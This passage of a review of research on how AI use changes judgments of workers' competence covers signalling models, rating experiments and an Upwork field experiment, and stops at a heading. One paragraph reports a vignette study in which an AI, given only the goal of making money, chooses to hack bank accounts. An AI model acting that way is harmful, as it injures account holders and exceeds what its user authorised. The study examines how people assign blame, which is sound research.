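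Li and colleagues then add career concerns. Strong doctors always know which place is critical, while weak doctors sometimes get it wrong, more often than the AI does. Both kinds are equally good at noticing things. An evaluator, perhaps the head of the department, wants to know which kind each doctor is, and sees what the doctor noted, the AI's output and reasons, and the doctor's diagnosis before and after using the AI. The doctors care only about the evaluator's opinion of them.

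In this setting, admitting an oversight does not make a doctor look weaker, because strong and weak doctors miss abnormalities equally often and both should correct themselves when the AI finds one. But when a doctor and the AI interpret an abnormality differently, deferring to the AI does suggest weakness, because a strong doctor never has a good reason to do it. If every doctor did what was best for the patient, the evaluator could be certain that those who deferred were weak and those who did not were strong.

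Weak doctors therefore also keep their own diagnosis when the AI disagrees, although they know the AI is more likely to be right. The evaluator expects this, and so learns nothing about a doctor's ability from it. If 30% of doctors are strong, a doctor who keeps their own diagnosis still has a 30% chance of being strong, while one who switched to the AI's would have no chance. The patient gets a worse diagnosis as a result. A hospital that looked only at its records of overridden advice might mistake this under-reliance for confidence.

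If the AI diagnoses an illness without giving reasons, a strong doctor who has called the patient healthy can no longer tell whether she missed an abnormality in the critical place or the AI based its diagnosis on the wrong place. In the first case the patient is ill, and in the second the patient is almost certainly healthy. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she missed an abnormality, she should change her diagnosis, and a weak doctor can then do the same without revealing that she is weak. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect, because the doctor has to average over two kinds of disagreement, only one of which would persuade her.

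Hiding the AI's reasons makes the strong doctor wrong in the 40% of these cases where she missed nothing and would have been right to stand firm. It also deprives doctors of useful details when the AI agrees with them. For example, an AI might output "healthy" after detecting an abnormality in a place it treated as unimportant, and a good doctor would have changed her mind if she had seen that detail. Hiding the reasons usually makes decisions worse when doctors have no career concerns. When they do, it is certain to improve accuracy only if there are enough weak doctors for their gains to outweigh the strong doctors' losses.

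The result needs several other assumptions, and some are doubtful. Doctors must be concerned only with their reputation for comprehension. In a job such as reading lung scans, where employers value the ability to spot abnormalities, an oversight would presumably be embarrassing too. False sightings must also be rare. If doctors and software never missed an abnormality but sometimes saw one that wasn't there, hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive. Missed evidence must cause disagreement often enough to sway even a strong doctor. Finally, weak doctors must be able to copy strong ones. Where a hospital audits decisions or demands a written justification that only a strong doctor could supply, standing by a decision becomes real evidence of skill, and hiding the reasons may no longer help.

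A simpler remedy is to let doctors consult the AI in private, so that the evaluator sees only the final diagnosis. Li and colleagues show that this can also improve decisions. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) found that workers relied on AI less, and did worse, when others could see how much they used it. But the evaluator then cannot see how the doctor handled a disagreement with the AI, which is the best evidence of supervisory competence.

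### Able experts who skip the test

In *Conspicuous by Its Absence* (Dai and Singh, 2020), the experts who make worse decisions for the sake of their reputation are the more able ones. A doctor has a private hunch about a patient, which is more accurate if she is more able. She can also order a test that reveals the patient's condition perfectly but is expensive and inconvenient for the patient. Dai and Singh count AI tools as tests. Other doctors who might refer patients to her see whether she ordered the test. She cares about the patient and about what those doctors think of her.

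In a hypothetical example, a correct diagnosis is worth 100 to the patient, and a test that costs 5 always provides one. An able doctor is right 90% of the time without the test, so ordering it gains her patient 5 after the cost. A weaker doctor is right 60% of the time, so ordering it gains her patient 35. If colleagues take skipping the test as a sign of ability, and looking able is worth 20 to a doctor, the able doctor skips the test because 20 is more than the 5 her patient would gain. The weaker doctor orders it because 20 is less than 35. The colleagues' belief is therefore correct, but the able doctor's patient is worse off by 5.

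Skipping the test is a convincing sign of ability only when the value of looking able is between 5 and 35. Below that range the able doctor would order the test too, and above it the weaker doctor would also skip it. The example also explains the odd result that doctors who care more about their patients may skip more tests. Greater concern for patients keeps weaker doctors from copying able ones, so skipping the test remains a convincing sign of ability even when reputation matters more.

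In this model, able doctors skip a useful test, while in the model of attention and comprehension, weak doctors ignore useful advice. The difference comes mostly from what the experts care about. Weak doctors who cared only about their reputation would copy anything that looked able, but concern for patients stops them. In both models, an expert who does without AI looks stronger, which agrees with studies cited by Dai and Singh in which colleagues thought less of doctors who relied on diagnostic aids. The assumption that the test is perfect matters a good deal, because real AI systems make mistakes. An able doctor may sometimes be right to ignore one, so an observer cannot assume that she is showing off.

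### The skills that a tool replaces

A new tool can affect the ability to do a task very differently from the ability to see what needs doing. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish three abilities. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out an improvement, for instance by doing the calculations and drawings for a new product. Opportunity judgment is the ability to recognise what could be improved. Payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the facts are known, as when a doctor chooses a treatment based on a diagnosis.

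In their first example a designer improves a product in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability *g*, and the work ends the first time she fails to spot one. If each improvement is worth *M* after the cost of making it, the whole project is worth

*gM* / (1 − *g*).

When *M* is 10, a designer who spots an improvement 50% of the time produces a value of 10, and one who does so 80% of the time produces 40. If both use a design program that raises *M* to 15, the values become 15 and 60, and the gap between the designers grows from 30 to 45. The program complements opportunity judgment because it makes every opportunity worth more. It replaces implementation skill because it does the calculations and drawings, so the designers put in less effort.

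Payoff judgment is usually a complement too. A more accurate diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who knows how to treat the disease. But doctors with a diagnostic AI put less effort into making the diagnosis themselves, and if that effort fell so far that results got worse, payoff judgment would no longer be a complement.

An employer who gives everyone the tool should therefore treat good results mostly as evidence of judgment, rather than of a mixture of craft and judgment as before. Agrawal and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest why AI might first narrow the differences between workers, by replacing implementation skill, and later widen them, by making judgment more valuable.

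All this assumes that the worker still recognises the opportunities. Agrawal and colleagues mention in a footnote that a tool might improve opportunity judgment, and they think generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment. If the AI spots half of the opportunities that each designer misses, the first designer's recognition rate rises from 50% to 75% and the second's from 80% to 90%. Under their formula, the designers' projects are then worth 45 and 135. The gap in value doubles even though the recognition rates are closer together, because each miss ends the project and the better designer now misses very little.

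Suppose instead that the AI spots 90% of opportunities on its own and neither designer ever notices one it misses. Both projects are then worth 135, and an employer can learn nothing about either designer from them. Once recognition is delegated, an employer can infer a person's judgment from results only if that person catches things the AI misses.

Agrawal and colleagues also expect full automation to become less likely as tools improve, because it requires a firm to specify the necessary judgment in advance. Coding agents make this prediction seem less certain, because they review, repair and approve changes to a program without anyone describing every possible fault beforehand.

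### When output stops revealing talent

Workers also consider employers when they decide what to produce. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, as long as able people find it easier to get. A good cover letter used to reveal ability in much the same way. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimate that before language models arrived, employers on an online labour platform would pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, but that afterwards they would not.

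In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model a contest, such as a take-home hiring test, in which each contestant divides effort between two kinds of work. Creative effort, such as framing the problem, is more productive for talented people. Mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code, is equally productive for everyone, and AI makes it more productive. The employer sees only the total performance. While AI is weak, contestants need creative effort to do well, and talented people perform better. Once AI is capable enough, everyone does best by relying on mechanistic effort alone. A good result then takes the same effort from everyone, so it no longer reveals talent.

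They tested part of this on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, using a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each. Stronger contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques and about the same number of mechanistic ones, and their scores were about 4% higher. The competitions took place before ChatGPT, so the results support the account of what happens when AI is weak, but they cannot test the predicted collapse.

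As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose setting tasks with a large creative part. This relies on their assumption that AI cannot supply that part, but the spanning-tree algorithm, whose human authors credited the main ideas to a model, is a clear exception. Another of their suggestions, which tests supervisory competence directly, may remain useful for longer. They report that Google is trying out interviews in which candidates use AI to repair a faulty program, and interviewers judge how well the candidates prompt the system and check its answers.

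Output can also keep revealing talent but require more effort from abler people. Suppose that looking able is worth 10 units of effort to a job applicant, and that each unit of quality in an application takes a weaker applicant 2 units of effort and an abler one 1. The abler applicant has to produce 5 units of quality, with an effort of 5, so that the weaker one gains nothing by matching it. If AI cuts the effort per unit of quality to 1 for the weaker applicant and 0.8 for the abler one, the abler applicant has to produce 10 units, with an effort of 8. The employer learns as much as before, but the abler applicant works harder for the same job.

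Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, proves a general version of this and adds the companies that sell the AI. A seller can profit from making its system more useful to weaker applicants, because abler ones then have to buy more help to stay ahead. Applicants in the model can also offer evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Longer trials generally help abler applicants stand out. But if an outside rule requires more testing, the seller may profit more by no longer serving abler applicants and helping weaker ones instead, and the employer may end up knowing less about the applicants.

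Vaccari names Cetemen and Ozdenoren's *AI and the market for signals* (2026) as the closest earlier work. It too finds that cheaper AI production can raise the standard a worker must reach to stand out, but in its model workers can also build skill and trade what they produce. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, describe Cetemen and Ozdenoren's result as the reverse of the usual rat race. In models like Spence's, people may put in too much effort to look able. But when workers can sell AI-made output on the side, effort stops being a sign of ability, and workers of every ability put too little into learning.

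Employers may respond by giving less weight to finished work. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models research assistants who hope that a professor's recommendation will get them into a doctoral programme. Assistants can use AI to pass off little effort as a lot, which Wang calls "effort laundering". Professors who want to keep a reputation for honest letters therefore have to base them on creative work they have watched the assistant do. AI also lets more assistants produce impressive work while the number of places stays the same, so each impressive piece improves an applicant's chances less.

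### Papers, interviews and a trap

In October 2026, Pal and Park published their own model for fields such as mathematics, where a strong paper used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject. Applicants have high, medium or low potential. Those with high or medium potential choose between studying their field deeply and studying it shallowly with AI, which is easier. High-potential applicants write many papers either way, but medium-potential ones do so only with AI. Low-potential applicants have few papers and little understanding. Recruiters see each applicant's number of papers and interview result. Everyone who understands the field passes the interview, and some of the others pass by luck.

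Five patterns are stable, meaning no applicant or recruiter would gain by being the only one to change strategy. The last column of the table shows the results when 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and the interview detects 90% of applicants who lack understanding.

| Who studies deeply | Whom recruiters hire | Share of hires who understand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | No hires |
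| High potential only | Those with many papers who pass | 86% |
| High and medium potential | All who pass | 98% |
| Medium potential only | Those with few papers who pass | 96% |
| Nobody | All with many papers | 0% |

The last pattern occurs when recruiters value papers enough to hire for them alone. A better interview then makes no difference, because recruiters hire even people who fail it. When papers alone are not enough to get someone hired, the pattern with no hires is always possible, and the other three can be possible too. The pattern a profession ends up in may depend on what people expect of each other.

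In the strangest pattern, only medium-potential applicants study deeply. Recruiters believe that anyone with many papers relied on AI. High-potential applicants cannot avoid having many papers, so studying deeply would not help them. They therefore don't do it, which makes the recruiters' belief correct.

The pattern with no hires is hard to escape. If nobody studies deeply, everyone who passes the interview was lucky, so recruiters learn nothing from a pass and hire nobody. A single applicant who did study deeply would look just like the lucky ones and would not be hired either. Pal and Park conclude that departments would have to commit together, in advance, to rewarding understanding. In their simulations, applicants and recruiters copy whatever is currently working for others like them, and populations often end up with nobody studying deeply, especially if the interview is inaccurate.

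The trap may be easier to escape than this suggests. It requires that no applicant at all studies deeply for its own sake. If one in ten did so out of interest, and the interview still caught 90% of the rest, Bayes' rule gives

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.53,

so more than half of those who passed would understand their field. Recruiters who valued understanding highly enough would then start hiring again, and other applicants would have a reason to study. Plenty of people go into mathematics out of interest.

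In another version of the model, high-potential applicants can use AI to write more papers than anyone could without it. Recruiters may then find it worthwhile to hire on output alone, in which case the most talented applicants stop studying deeply. Pal and Park suggest that departments announce beforehand that volume alone will not get anyone a job. They acknowledge that applicants in their model never gain understanding by working with AI. The model therefore excludes students who learn a field by checking and simplifying an AI's proofs, and who would have both the papers and the understanding.

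## Rating experiments on how observers judge people who use AI

Recruiters in the economic models know how much AI helps workers of each ability, but most observers have to guess. Psychologists study those guesses with rating experiments, in which they ask people to rate a worker and randomly choose who reads that the worker used AI. Everything else stays the same, so a difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the mention of AI.

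In most of these experiments, observers rated people lower when they used AI. The difference ranges from zero to more than two points on a seven-point scale, depending on who does the rating and what the AI did.

### Help from AI and help from a colleague

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, with methods and predictions registered in advance. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs. In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, easier to replace, less diligent and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool.

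Those fears had some basis. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help. They rated the employees helped by AI as less competent, less diligent, less independent and lazier than those in either other group. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

Help from a coworker can also explain a good result, so if raters had only been discounting for help, AI and coworker help should have lowered the employee's ratings by about the same amount. In an early summary of the work, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), Reif and colleagues suggest that AI reduces the effort and ability a result requires, and that observers therefore infer that the user has little of either. That inference goes further than discounting, which gives observers no reason to think the worker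 weak.

In the hiring experiment, 801 people first did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. The payment makes it more likely that these choices reflected what managers believed, but the two groups could not both have been right about who would do the task better.

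In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Raters who did not use AI thought candidates who used it were lazier and therefore a worse fit, especially for the manual task. For the digital task, raters considered AI users a slightly better fit. Fit for a job differs from unaided ability, since an employer may expect good emails from someone who could not write them alone.

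People object to some AI use for reasons that have little to do with competence. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes a 2025 study by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people criticised AI use much more for social tasks than for writing code or organising schedules. Everett says this is because handing a social task to AI suggests the person doesn't care much about it.

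### The same code, with and without AI

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment that Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu ran inside a large technology company. In it, 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Reviewers who believed that AI had helped rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average.

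Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives the figures behind that percentage. The average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings were, gives an effect size (*d*) of 0.31, which is fairly small. A randomly chosen reviewer from the AI group would give a lower rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ratings of the code hardly changed, at 7.02 and 6.90, so the reviewers found the work about equally good but rated the engineer as less competent.

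The average combines very different reactions:

| Who rated whom | Drop in competence rating when AI helped |
|---|---|
| All reviewers, male author | 0.41 |
| All reviewers, female author | 0.83 |
| Reviewers who had adopted the company's AI tool | No significant drop |
| Reviewers who had not adopted it | 0.90 |
| Men who had not adopted it, female author | 1.79 |

Gai told HR Reporter in *‘Competence penalty’* that male authors faced no penalty for using AI, which does not fit the 0.41-point drop. With roughly 250 reviewers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

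Reviewers also credited women with 35% of their AI-assisted work and men with 40% of theirs. The difference in competence ratings remained after adjusting for this. Company records show that, among engineers who had used the tool, the median woman had copied 15 lines of its code and the median man 34, so they don't support crediting women with less.

Acar and colleagues say the penalty was also worse for older workers, but the experiment varied only the author's sex. The evidence about age comes from the company's records, in which engineers aged 32 or over used the tool less, and from a survey of 919 engineers. On the survey's seven-point scale, older engineers agreed slightly more than younger ones (an average of 1.96 versus 1.77) that their manager would think less of their coding if they used AI. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most engineers expected little or no penalty.

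Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a similar experiment at Microsoft in late 2025 and found no penalty. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code. The supposed authors were either beginners or senior engineers, and a sentence in the accompanying note said whether AI had helped. Mentioning AI lowered competence ratings by 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. A penalty like the one Gai and colleagues found would have been about 0.28. The seniority label did affect ratings, with the same reviewers judging senior authors 0.18 standard deviations more competent than beginners for identical code.

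Of the Microsoft engineers, 98% used AI to write code, compared with 41% at the other company. The null result is therefore consistent with the other company's results, where reviewers who had adopted AI did not penalize its use. But some Microsoft engineers may have missed the disclosure, which was one sentence in the note, while the author's title was at the top of the page. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had noticed it. At least some had, because reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written responses about AI-labelled code and in 7 of 236 about the rest. If the disclosure did not affect those who missed it, the result rules out a penalty of 0.28 among those who noticed only if they made up more than about 46% of reviewers (0.13/0.28).

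None of these studies assigned raters to become AI users. People who already think well of AI users may be more likely to adopt AI, so giving a sceptical reviewer the tool might not change how they judge others who use it. Butler and colleagues also cite thirteen experiments on trust by Schilke and Reimann, in which raters who liked technology penalised AI use less but still penalised it.

### The penalty in 2026

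*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the workplace software company Atlassian, reports an experiment from spring 2026, when AI use in offices was already common. In it, 961 US office workers evaluated the same email summarising a business proposal. Those who read that the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. They also rated the writer "10x lazier", which is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 10% or from 5% to 50%.

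When the writer said that AI had saved time, 45% of raters rated the writer's effort as good, compared with 56% when the writer said that it had helped to support the team and the client. The email was the same in both cases, so raters were partly judging motives. The belief that AI users are lazy almost disappeared among raters whose own workplaces celebrated AI, and these raters considered AI users more efficient. Atlassian measured competence too, but its published findings are mainly about laziness, effort and recommendations.

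The comparison group read nothing about whether the writer had used AI. In a separate Atlassian survey, 94% of office workers had used AI in the previous month. A rater who knew this should have suspected that a writer who didn't mention AI had used it too. The disclosure then added little information about how the email was written, and the loss of 24 points looks more like a punishment for mentioning AI than a careful estimate of ability.

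### How patients and colleagues rate doctors

Psychologists studied this question in medicine long before chatbots. In 2007 Hal Arkes and two colleagues had students, clinic patients and medical students read about doctors who made a diagnosis with or without a computer aid. All three groups rated the unaided doctor as the best diagnostician. In 2013 Victoria Shaffer, Arkes and others found that readers gave lower ratings to a doctor who used a computer aid but not to one who asked an expert colleague. Reif and colleagues later found a similar difference between AI and human help in office work.

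Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for a fictitious family doctor. The advertisements differed only in whether they mentioned AI and what the doctor used it for. Participants rated the doctor and their own willingness to make an appointment from 1 to 5.

| AI use mentioned | Competence | *d* | Willingness to book | *d* |
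|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | | 3.61 | |
| Administration | 3.71 | 0.16 | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 0.22 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 0.30 | 3.15 | 0.41 |

The three kinds of AI use did not differ significantly. The averages fall in the order one might expect, but even a doctor who used AI only for administration, and would still do all the diagnosing and treating, lost some standing. Discounting cannot explain this, because the advertisements did not describe any success that could be partly credited to the AI. The ratings must instead reflect beliefs about the kind of doctor who uses AI, or about the care such a doctor gives.

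Adding a doctor may not restore confidence in an AI's advice either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), the same three researchers gave 1,050 people medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or both. Readers considered the human's advice more reliable than the AI's (*d* = 0.28) and trusted the joint advice no more than the AI's alone.

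Fellow clinicians reacted much more strongly than the public. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale, they rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 when no AI was involved, 4.99 when the doctor used AI only to verify a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main decision tool. The drop from 5.93 to 3.79 is an effect size (*d*) of about 1.5, several times larger than any effect in the advertising study.

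A low rating for the doctor who relied mainly on AI is understandable, because that doctor had delegated much of the work that would have shown clinical skill. It is harder to justify penalizing the doctor who used AI for verification, since that doctor had reached a decision before checking it. The clinicians may have taken the checking as a sign of self-doubt, even though they rated AI as somewhat useful for accuracy. The study was also small. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those who chose to answer may have had stronger views than the rest.

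Most patients in the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with technology. People in a focus group know the question is about AI and may give the answer that sounds reasonable, which is harder in an experiment that shows each person only one version. But these patients were also thinking about doctors they knew, and several said their trust came from years of personal contact.

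### Credit and blame shared with a machine

Some experiments measure how much of an outcome people attribute to the person and how much to the AI. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver delegated recognition to the assistant but still had to steer or brake. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant each were on a scale from −100 to 100.

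When the driver avoided a crash, participants rated the driver 43 points lower with the assistant active than with it switched off, and rated the assistant 137 points higher. They held the driver and the active assistant about equally responsible. When the car crashed, they rated the driver only 28 points lower with the assistant active, and held the driver much more responsible than the assistant. The AI therefore reduced the driver's credit for a success more than the driver's blame for a failure. For the invented firm in the economic models, too, a failure with AI was stronger evidence than a success.

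Longin and colleagues also gave 194 people the crash story without describing the warning system as AI. The system then gained no responsibility, though participants called both the AI and the ordinary system a tool. The effect on the driver is less clear. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the ordinary system was active. This difference was not significant in their main analysis, but it is not far from the 28-point drop with AI.

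How people describe an AI affects which humans get credit for its work, even when those humans' skill is unchanged. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait generated by an algorithm for $432,500, with publicity claiming that an AI had created art. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that people who thought of AI as more human-like gave it more responsibility, and that changing the description changed the credit. According to MIT Sloan's *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020), calling the AI a tool increased the credit for people such as the one who ran the code. Describing it in human terms increased the credit for the AI and for the technologist who wrote the code.

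People also give users more credit when the AI's ability comes partly from the user. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for good text from a language model trained on the users' own earlier writing than for good text from a standard model. This distinction is reasonable, since the earlier writing was the user's work. For harmful text, the type of model mostly made no difference to how much blame users received.

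Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much a person delegated. About 160 participants read about money stolen by hacking bank accounts. Depending on the version, the human asked the AI to hack the accounts, asked it only to make money and left the method to the AI, or had no part in setting the goal or the method. Participants rated the human and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

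| Who decided | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human set goal and means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human set goal, AI set means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI set goal and means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Almost all of the change came when the AI chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well added little. However, participants treated humans and machines differently. When the AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it, participants rated the human at 83 as a cause and the AI at 57.

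In another version, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a separate tool that carried them out. When the human had set only the goal, participants rated the tool at 78 and the language model at 69, so carrying out the theft counted for somewhat more than planning it. The human's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the human had done the same thing in both versions. All of these stories ended in a crime, and people may divide credit for a success differently.

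*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* shows a similar shift in perceived responsibility for a legal decision. As the AI's involvement rose from low to high, the average rating of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

### A calculated share to compare with the ratings

None of those ratings can be called too high or too low without an independent measure of what the human contributed. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used one, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. Their measure is the human's unique share in determining the outcome. If someone who knows the AI's output can always predict the final decision, the human's share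 is zero. If the AI's output gives no clue to the final decision, the share is 100%. In symbols, it is

*H*(*Z* | *A*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Z* is the final decision, *A* is the AI's output, *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the decision beforehand, and *H*(*Z* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the AI's output is known.

The invented doctor who worked with a 90% accurate AI overrode it in 48 of 1,000 cases. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the doctor overrides both equally often, an observer's initial uncertainty about the doctor's decision is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. After seeing the AI's answer, the observer still has a 4.8% chance of being wrong about the decision, which leaves about 0.28 bits of uncertainty, so the doctor's share is 28%.

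This measures influence, not competence, so an observer could estimate the human's share perfectly and still not know whether the human had helped. A doctor who overrode the AI in 48 randomly chosen cases would also have a share of 28%, but would lower accuracy from 90% to about 86%, while the invented doctor raised it to 91.2%.

Douer and Meyer had participants classify items with the help of automated systems of varying quality. They compared the model's prediction of each participant's share in the work with the participant's actual share and with how responsible the participant felt. All three mostly rose and fell together, but the main exception was that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so had a larger share than they should have. The participants were judging their own part in the work, so the results do not show how accurately an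 outside observer would judge it. Outside observers can misjudge people's responsibility, since *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

### Bias or sound inference

AI-assisted work is usually weaker evidence of unaided ability, so a lower rating for an AI user is not always prejudice. In the code study, the 9% penalty might even be too small if the AI could have written all the code. Reviewers who had used the company's tool were better placed to know what it could do, and they imposed no significant penalty, which suggests that the other reviewers overestimated the tool. But as AI users themselves, they also had a personal reason to think well of people who use AI.

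The experiments cannot settle this, because most of the workers in them are imaginary, so there is no actual ability to compare with the ratings. A better test would collect ratings of real people who use AI and then measure how well they work without it. The hiring experiment came closest, since its candidates were real and their performance determined the managers' pay.

Raters also met each worker only once. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker among people who already know each other, for instance when someone with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI. Colleagues who have watched that person work for years without AI should hardly change their minds because of one AI-assisted report.

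Norms about disclosing AI use are changing as well. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), about 12% of respondents wanted colleagues to state both that they had used AI and how much it had contributed. Another 5% saw no need for special disclosure or thought people were obliged to use AI, and one called it "irresponsible to not use AI if you have access to it." *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once AI use is standard, whether a worker uses it reveals less about them, and people respond more to what the work achieves.

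Even if observers stopped penalizing people for using AI, they could still misjudge competence. A reviewer who rates AI-assisted and unaided authors the same may be unprejudiced, or may be giving authors credit for code that the AI wrote. Giving that credit becomes a more serious mistake as AI does more of the work.

The ratings also provide little evidence about supervisory competence. Yang and colleagues distinguished relying on AI from using it to verify a decision, but none of these 2025 and 2026 experiments compared ratings of someone who caught an AI's mistake with ratings of someone who missed it.

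## Labour-market experiments and data on pay and hiring

Unlike imaginary workers given a low rating, real workers can lose pay or a job because they used AI. Those who expect this may use it less, even when it would improve their work. Economists and psychologists have looked for both effects by hiring freelancers, paying bonuses and analysing millions of job applications.

### Workers whose AI use was visible

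In July 2025 the economist David Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The March 2026 version of *Barriers to AI Adoption* describes the job. Each freelancer earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and ovens. After choosing a category, they saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. They knew the system was right 85% of the time. They also knew that 30% of them would get a second job at twice the pay, and that a human-resources specialist's scores would influence who got it.

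Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups and told each group what the specialist would see:

- In the private group, the specialist would see only the percentage of a worker's final answers that were correct.
- In the public group, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- In the reassurance group, the specialist would see the same two figures, and Almog added that he had assured the specialist of every candidate's good record on Upwork.

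All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each of them would be in another session of the same task with the same AI, so they did not need to prove that they could do the task without it.

Even so, workers used the AI less when the specialist could see it. The public and reassurance groups behaved almost identically, so the table combines them.

| | AI use private | AI use visible |
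|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The switching rates cover all the photographs, including those where the worker and the AI agreed from the start. When they disagreed, workers switched 64% of the time in private and 56% of the time when the specialist could see it.

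Visibility made workers more reluctant to accept the AI's answers, but no better at telling when it was wrong. Almog simulated what would have happened if the private group had rejected a random 14% of the AI answers they accepted. Their gain from the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the other workers' gain of 20.3 points.

A worker who always switched would have scored about 85%. The private group scored almost six points lower, and visibility lowered scores by another 2.7 points, so most of the under-reliance was unrelated to the specialist.

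### What the workers were afraid of showing

After the last photograph, Almog let the workers choose one sentence for the company to include in its public feedback on their Upwork profiles, an option he had not mentioned before. The sentence could say that they worked hard, that they were highly skilled at such tasks, or that they had confidence in their own judgment. Future employers would read the feedback, so workers had good reason to choose carefully.

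In the private group, 57% chose effort, 31% chose skill and 12% chose confidence. Almog told the other workers that the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average, and 26% of them chose confidence. He concludes that workers feared heavy AI use would make them look unsure of their own judgment.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they reminded workers that heavy reliance on AI might worry employers and that the sentence they chose could help. But a later questionnaire gave a similar result. Its 283 respondents rated confidence as the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important in work involving AI. About 30% of those asked also wanted their AI use left out of the feedback, and Almog then removed that information for everyone.

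Confidence was an odd trait to advertise in this job. No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, so workers gave more wrong answers when they trusted their own judgment too much.

The reassurance did not reduce workers' avoidance of AI either. Their switching rate fell by 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 points in the public group, a difference that could easily be chance. If workers avoid AI to prove their ability, as models of career concerns assume, they should worry less when the evaluator already thinks well of them. Workers often explained that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

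### A penalty that workers overestimated

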